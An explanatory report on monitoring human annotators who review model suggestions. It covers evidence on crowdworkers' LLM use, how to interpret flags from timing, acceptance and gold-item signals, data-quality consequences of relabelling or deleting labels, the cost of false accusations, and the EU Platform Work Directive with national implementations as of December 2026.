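*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. The consent form told participants that the researchers would record what they typed and where they clicked. The researchers suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific (95% interval about 3% to 19%) and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk (about 71% to 91%) of using a model for at least one written answer, but could not confirm who had used one. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants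 also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

Asking people not to use AI might help. In another group of 50 on Prolific, who promised to work without it, the researchers suspected nobody. But the difference between four suspected users and none could easily be chance. Suspected users did not finish faster than the others, so flagging people with short times would have been a poor way to find them.

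Older data suggest the same. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked 168 people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts and warned them that the researchers would inspect some of the summaries. They estimated that about a third used a model anyway. In a second study with 720 people, a direct request not to use AI, together with obstacles to using it, cut estimated use from about 28% to 16%. People who said they knew of studies tracking AI use were no less likely to use it. The researchers didn't decide who knew about such studies, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a warning, but it doesn't support the idea that awareness alone deters people.

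Fewer people seem to hand over an entire survey. The preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* measured how often AI agents responded in place of people. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), chatbots had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms, though the figure for Mechanical Turk was about 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the preprint's authors work for Prolific. The 16% and the 83.7% are not directly comparable, because using a model to write one answer is very different from letting it complete the whole survey.

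These studies involved surveys and writing, where a model can save a lot of effort. Pressing "accept" takes almost no effort, so annotators who review suggestions may have less reason to consult another model. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial with about 3,000 participants that runs until the end of 2026. It should show more about how economic incentives affect AI use, but it also uses a survey.

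### What to tell annotators

**The case for telling annotators what the team measures.** Annotators can correct mistakes in the measurements only if they know what the team records. For example, an annotator who knows that the timer stops when they switch tabs can explain that they keep the guidelines open in another tab. Openness may also help morale, since Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. The law may require some disclosure anyway.

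Openness might also improve the work. *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance* reports a field experiment in which strictly non-productive time fell by 11%, relative to a control group, among employees with access to performance data. Strictly productive time seemed to rise by less, so some of the time saved may not have gone into useful work. In the Amazon experiment with visible gold, workers who saw their results and a warning about poor ones did somewhat better than those who saw neither. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, showing people their ratings did not make them less accurate.

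Workers who could see the 70% accuracy standard didn't slack off, so there is little evidence that annotators who know an accuracy standard will do just enough to meet it. There still seems to be a good reason to keep time limits private, because annotators can meet a ten-second minimum by doing nothing for ten seconds, whereas they can meet an accuracy standard only by getting items right. This argument rests on reasoning rather than on an experiment.

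There is better evidence that strict visible standards drive people away. Targets may also make the job less pleasant. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −.25 with performance targets and −.08 without them. The correlation between monitoring and performance was about the same with or without targets. The −.25 figure comes from only two samples totaling 120 people, so it could easily change with more data.

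A team can tell annotators that it records the time they spend on each item, compares their acceptance rate with the accuracy of the suggestions, and includes some items with known answers. It can also explain why it monitors them and what happens after it flags someone, without revealing the exact thresholds or which items are gold. It should still give annotators a rough idea of what counts as too fast, such as less time than anyone would need to read the item, because otherwise careful people may slow down for no reason.

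### Missing evidence on work with suggestions

No published experiment seems to have compared how many wrong suggestions are accepted by annotators who are told about time checks or gold items and by annotators who are not. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues tested this. The closest thing to an announced check is the accuracy bonus in the emissions experiment. Crowdworkers who were offered it knew that their work would be scored, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. The risk of losing the job might affect annotators more than the chance of a 75 pence bonus.

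A large project could run the missing experiment. It could tell all its annotators that it monitors their work, as openness and perhaps the law require, but give a random half of them a detailed account of the three signals. Suppose 200 annotators all review the same 100 items as part of their ordinary work, so that one set of blind labels covers everyone, and 15 of the items have wrong suggestions. If annotators' true missed-error rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The experiment could then detect a fall in the missed-error rate from 42.5% to 30%, but not to 38%.

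The project would also have to measure each annotator's missed-error rate before the announcement. Otherwise, if rubber-stampers leave and the average rate falls, it could look as if the remaining annotators had improved.

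## What to do when an annotator is flagged

A careless annotator, a quick expert and someone confused by a rule can all trigger the same flag. Reading the three signals together gives the team a likely explanation, which it should then try to disprove.

### Four flagged records

The four invented annotators below review messages of about 30 words, and 85% of the suggestions they see are right. Most of their colleagues take about 20 seconds per message. At 600 words a minute, reading a message takes three seconds, so a four-second review is very quick but possible. Each annotator has had ten gold items with wrong suggestions, some with obvious errors and some with errors that break an annotation rule.

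| | Acceptance rate | Median time | Errors caught out of ten | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 97% | 4 s | 1 | Probable rubber-stamping |
| Ben | 86% | 4 s | 9 | Fast expert |
| Clara | 95% | 35 s | 3 | Anchoring or misunderstood rules |
| Dan | 85% | 5 s | 2 | Probable random rejection |

If 85% of the suggestions Ana saw were right, she must have missed at least 80% of the errors, and her gold score is consistent with that. The best check is to get blind labels for 100 suggestions she accepted. About 14 should be wrong if she is rubber-stamping, compared with three or four for a careful annotator. If only three are wrong, she probably had an unusually easy batch, and her acceptance rate is no longer evidence of rubber-stamping. The team should then find out whether the nine gold errors she missed all depend on the same rule.

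**Ben** is under suspicion only because of his speed. His acceptance rate fits someone who catches 90% of errors and rarely rejects a correct suggestion. But he may have learned to recognise gold items and be checking only those carefully. Among 100 suggestions he accepted, about two should be wrong if his gold score is typical of his work, and about 15 if he rejects ordinary suggestions at random. Alternatively, he might be using a browser extension that asks another model. Blind labels would not reveal this, since a good model catches errors too, so the team could ask him to talk through a few new items on a call.

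**Clara** takes her time but has missed at least two thirds of the errors. An annotator who reads nothing and catches 5% of errors by luck would have only about a 1% chance of catching three or more out of ten. The team can give her 20 similar items that the model got wrong, without suggestions. If she gets 14 right, the suggestions are probably leading her to the wrong answer. If she gets six right, she does no better alone, and the likely cause is the rules or the difficulty of the items. Neither conclusion holds if the 35 seconds are mostly idle time. She might be reading a third of the messages and leaving the rest open while she does something else. If so, her times won't rise with the length of the message.

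Dan's 85% acceptance rate would pass a naive check. But if he misses 80% of errors, he must also be rejecting about 14% of correct suggestions to reach that rate, which is close to the 20% of wrong ones he rejects. Someone who rejects 15% of suggestions at random would catch at least two gold errors out of ten 46% of the time. If blind labels for 20 of his rejections show that most of those suggestions were wrong, he is reading the items and the gold result was misleading. If about three were wrong, he may be rejecting at random or applying a rule backwards. Showing him the same 20 items a few weeks later would help to tell which. He will reject most of them again if he has a mistaken rule, but only about three if he is rejecting at random.

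### From the flag to a decision

The team should start by checking its own log, because a faulty timer alone can explain a flag. It can replay the recorded events for ten of the annotator's fastest acceptances and look for queued submissions or a clock that started late. It should also check whether other people using the same browser or tool version have unusually short times. The team should not change the annotator's pay or access to work until it has finished these checks.

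The next step is to check the blind sample of accepted items, which may not give a clear result. If eight of 100 accepted suggestions are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%. That range starts just above a careful annotator's rate and is wide enough to include a rubber-stamper's. The best guess is that the annotator catches about half of the errors, but the team needs a few hundred more labels before acting on that.

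The team should then ask the annotator, before it reaches a conclusion. It helps to show them specific items, say what the log recorded and ask how they worked. The items should be recent, because failing to remember a message from three weeks ago proves nothing. The annotator may know about something the log missed, such as a preview window where the timer does not run, and the team can check most explanations of this kind. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), a review of research on annotators, reports that crowdworkers' work is often rejected because of unclear instructions and a lack of meaningful feedback channels.

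What happens next depends on the cause:

- If the annotator misunderstood a rule, the team explains it and tests them again with new gold items on that rule.
- If the suggestions are anchoring them, the team can move them to blind labelling, or hide each suggestion until they have given a first answer.
- If they rubber-stamped or rejected at random, the team tells them what the blind labels showed and checks another few hundred items before deciding whether to end the work.
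- If they are simply fast, the team clears the flag and records why, so that the same speed doesn't trigger another one next month.

Ending an annotator's work without a second chance is easier to justify when there is clear evidence of deception, such as a script that presses "accept". Even then, withholding pay may not be the best response. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) notes that Mechanical Turk advises requesters who are sure an account is a bot to pay it and report it.

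### Relabelling, down-weighting or keeping the labels

If Ana did rubber-stamp, her labels are about 85% accurate, the same as the suggestions. If the team needs human judgements, for example to evaluate the model, someone else should relabel all of her items. The team can keep her labels if it only needs training data of that accuracy, provided it records them as the model's. To find out how far back the problem goes, the team can check a sample of her accepted items from each earlier month, working backwards until the error rate falls to a careful annotator's level.

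Unread acceptances are especially harmful in a majority vote. Suppose two rubber-stampers and a careful annotator review the same item, and only the careful one rejects the suggestion. A majority vote would keep it. But if the careful annotator accepts 97% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, about 82% of the suggestions they reject are wrong. The other two votes contain no information about the item, so they should get zero weight and leave that figure unchanged.

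Down-weighting makes more sense when the team suspects that an annotator reads only some items but can't tell which. If the annotator seems to read half, their vote might count for half as much as a careful annotator's. This is a rough adjustment, and relabelling is better for items where the vote is close. The team should keep Ben's labels at full weight once the blind sample shows that he isn't rubber-stamping.

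Deleting only the fast acceptances skews the dataset towards hard items, because careful annotators also accept easy items quickly. Suppose careful annotators review 600 easy items, for which 95% of suggestions are right, and 400 hard ones, for which 70% are right. They accept 559 easy and 296 hard suggestions. If the team deletes every acceptance below the time threshold, it removes half of the easy acceptances and 5% of the hard ones.

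| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 706 |
| Share that are hard | 40% | 55% |
| Share of suggestions rejected | 15% | 21% |
| Share of suggestions that are right | 85% | 79% |

Anyone who evaluates the model on the remaining items will underestimate it by about six points, even though no annotator did anything wrong. In preference data, most of the deleted comparisons would have an obvious winner, so a reward model would learn mainly from close comparisons.

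Relabelling the fast acceptances avoids this bias. If the team can't relabel them, it can give the remaining easy items more weight, about 1.8 each in the example, to restore the original mix. This only partly corrects the bias, because the easiest items are still missing. Deleting all of one annotator's labels can cause a similar bias if that person handled most of the work in one language or subject.

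### When most annotators shift together

The median acceptance rate helps distinguish a problem with individual annotators from a problem with the project. If 30 of 200 annotators go from accepting 86% of suggestions to accepting 99%, the average rises by about two points but the median barely moves. If the median rises to 92%, at least half of the annotators are accepting suggestions at or above that rate, and retraining them one by one is unlikely to help.

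If the annotators' rates shift together, the cause may be a better model or an easier batch. As at Headway, the team can't tell from the rates alone whether the work has improved, so it should draw a new blind sample. If the sample shows that annotators are missing more errors, the team should look at what changed for all of them around the time of the shift.

**Pay per item.** At 10 cents a message, an annotator who takes 20 seconds per message earns $18 an hour, and one who takes four seconds earns $90. If the rate falls to 6 cents, the slower annotator must work at 12 seconds per message to earn the same $18. If times drop across the team in the week of a pay cut, the cause is probably the pay rather than laziness.

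A quota of 1,800 messages in an eight-hour day leaves 16 seconds for each, without breaks. If checking a message properly takes 20 seconds and rubber-stamping one takes four, an annotator can meet the quota only by rubber-stamping at least a quarter of the messages. The team can do this calculation before it sets a quota.

If accepting a suggestion takes one click and correcting it takes an extra 15 seconds of typing, annotators are tempted to let errors through, as seems to have happened in the emissions experiment. At $18 an hour, those 15 seconds are worth 7.5 cents, which is most of the pay for one message. The team could give "right" and "wrong" a button each and pay separately for corrections.

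The team can test any of these explanations by changing the pay, the quota or the screen for a random half of the annotators and comparing missed-error rates. If the rate is lower in that half, the flags mostly reflected a fault in the project, and the team should withdraw any warnings based on them.

### What a false accusation costs

In the earlier example of 200 annotators, 20 of whom rubber-stamped, a single signal flagged 14 rubber-stampers and 18 careful annotators. A team that withheld pay from everyone flagged would punish more careful annotators than rubber-stampers.

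There seems to be no direct research on annotators wrongly accused of rubber-stamping, but there is evidence on rejected work more generally. *Digital Labour Platforms* (Berg et al., 2018) reports on an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 workers in 75 countries who did small online tasks. Nearly nine in ten had had work rejected without pay, according to a 2019 VoxEU column by the survey team. Some rejections may have been justified, but many workers considered them unfair, and the column lists unclear instructions, badly designed tasks and technical errors among the causes. Requesters often gave little or no reason, and workers had few ways to appeal.

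Later figures suggest that unpaid work is still common. Fairwork, a research project that assesses digital labour platforms, surveyed more than 750 online workers in 100 countries, and 31% said they had not been paid for work they had done (HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*). Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour* reports that 12 of the 16 platforms Fairwork assessed, including Mechanical Turk, gave no proof that they always pay for finished work or that workers earn at least the minimum wage.

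Lost pay may be the lesser harm to a worker whose items are rejected. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* explains that a rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which can shut them out of better-paid tasks. Suppose those tasks require a rate of 98%, and a worker has had 20 of 2,000 items rejected, which is 99% approved. If a team wrongly rejects the worker's next 100 items, the rate falls to 94.3%. The worker then needs 3,900 approvals in a row to get back to 98%. At 20 seconds an item, that takes almost 22 hours, all on tasks that accept a lower rate. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the work of earning such qualifications as hidden labour spread over a long period.

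*Boomerang* (2019), a study of reputation systems on crowdsourcing platforms, argues that workers easily exploit requesters who accept everything, and that low-quality work becomes the norm. But a team can act on bad work without withholding pay by paying for the completed items, relabeling them and offering that person no new ones. This limits the harm if the accusation is false. The team loses what it paid for some bad labels, which is usually small compared with what a careful annotator could lose.

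### Which annotators EU law protects

The main European law on this kind of monitoring is the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*. It covers digital labour platforms, defined as services that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, operate at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work itself can be entirely online. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, mention platforms that distribute small tasks "such as tagging", so much paid annotation should qualify.

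Whether the directive applies depends on where the annotator works. A platform based in California has to comply for an annotator in Milan, but an annotator in Nairobi who works for a platform in Berlin is not protected. The directive excludes websites that only list offers of work, and services that organise volunteers. Annotators hired through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those hired directly. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company whose salaried staff annotate its own data in an office.

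The rules on monitoring apply to self-employed people as well as employees. Monitoring may also affect whether an annotator is classed as an employee. The directive presumes employment when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and automated monitoring is one of the relevant facts.

### Disclosure, human decisions and review

A log of times, acceptance rates and gold scores fits the directive's definition of an automated monitoring system. If a flag also influences an annotator's assignments, pay or account, the software that produces it is an automated decision-making system. This is true even when a manager makes the final decision, because the definition of an automated decision-making system includes systems that only support decisions.

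| What the platform does | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Monitors annotators' work | Written notice of what it monitors, why and how, by the first working day and before any change to the monitoring |
| Uses flags in decisions about annotators | An explanation of the main parameters, their relative importance and the grounds for sanctions |
| Restricts, suspends or closes an account | A decision by a human being, and written reasons by the day it takes effect if an automated system supported it |
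| Refuses payment with the support of an automated system | Written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| Receives a request to review such a decision | A written, substantiated reply within two weeks |

The directive doesn't mention exact thresholds or the identity of gold items, so keeping those private is probably compatible with it, but the rules are too new for courts to have settled the point. It forbids platforms from using these systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state. A team can notice that someone's times fell after lunch, but software that infers boredom or stress from mouse movements would be hard to defend.

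Limiting the work a person can get through their account counts as restricting it. A platform that lets software quietly send a flagged annotator fewer tasks would therefore break the rule that a human must make that decision. It is less certain that a human must also make the decision to refuse payment for a single item, because that depends on whether the loss is as serious as having an account restricted.

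The people who oversee these systems need the competence, training and authority to override them. A manager who confirms every flag without reading it is also rubber-stamping a machine's suggestions, and the team can check managers with the same arithmetic it uses for annotators. If 44% of flags are true and a manager confirms 95% of all flags, the manager has confirmed at least 91% of the false ones.

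If a decision infringed the annotator's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The rights to an explanation and review don't extend to "business users", who are covered by a separate EU regulation. These users sell goods or services to consumers, so the exception probably affects few annotators.

### National laws in December 2026

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). Poland had a draft, but its labour minister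 expected the law to take effect only in 2027 (Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*).

Italy's decree took effect on the day of the deadline and explicitly includes remote work. As Lavori Pubblici explains in *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026), closing an account is void unless a human made the decision. The platform may suspend an account for up to 72 hours to prevent fraud or unauthorised access, or to protect safety. Annotators can request a written explanation, due within 15 days, and then a review, due within 14 days. Fines range from €3,000 to €10,000, and can reach €60,000 for serious violations affecting at least 50 workers (Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026)).

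After lobbying by large platforms, Estonia adopted only the required minimum, but its law still requires a person to make decisions on accounts and limits reviews to 14 days (ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*). Lithuania's changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

In EU countries without a national law implementing the directive, an annotator generally can't enforce it against a private company, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies there. When software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Outside the EU, protection depends on local law. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.
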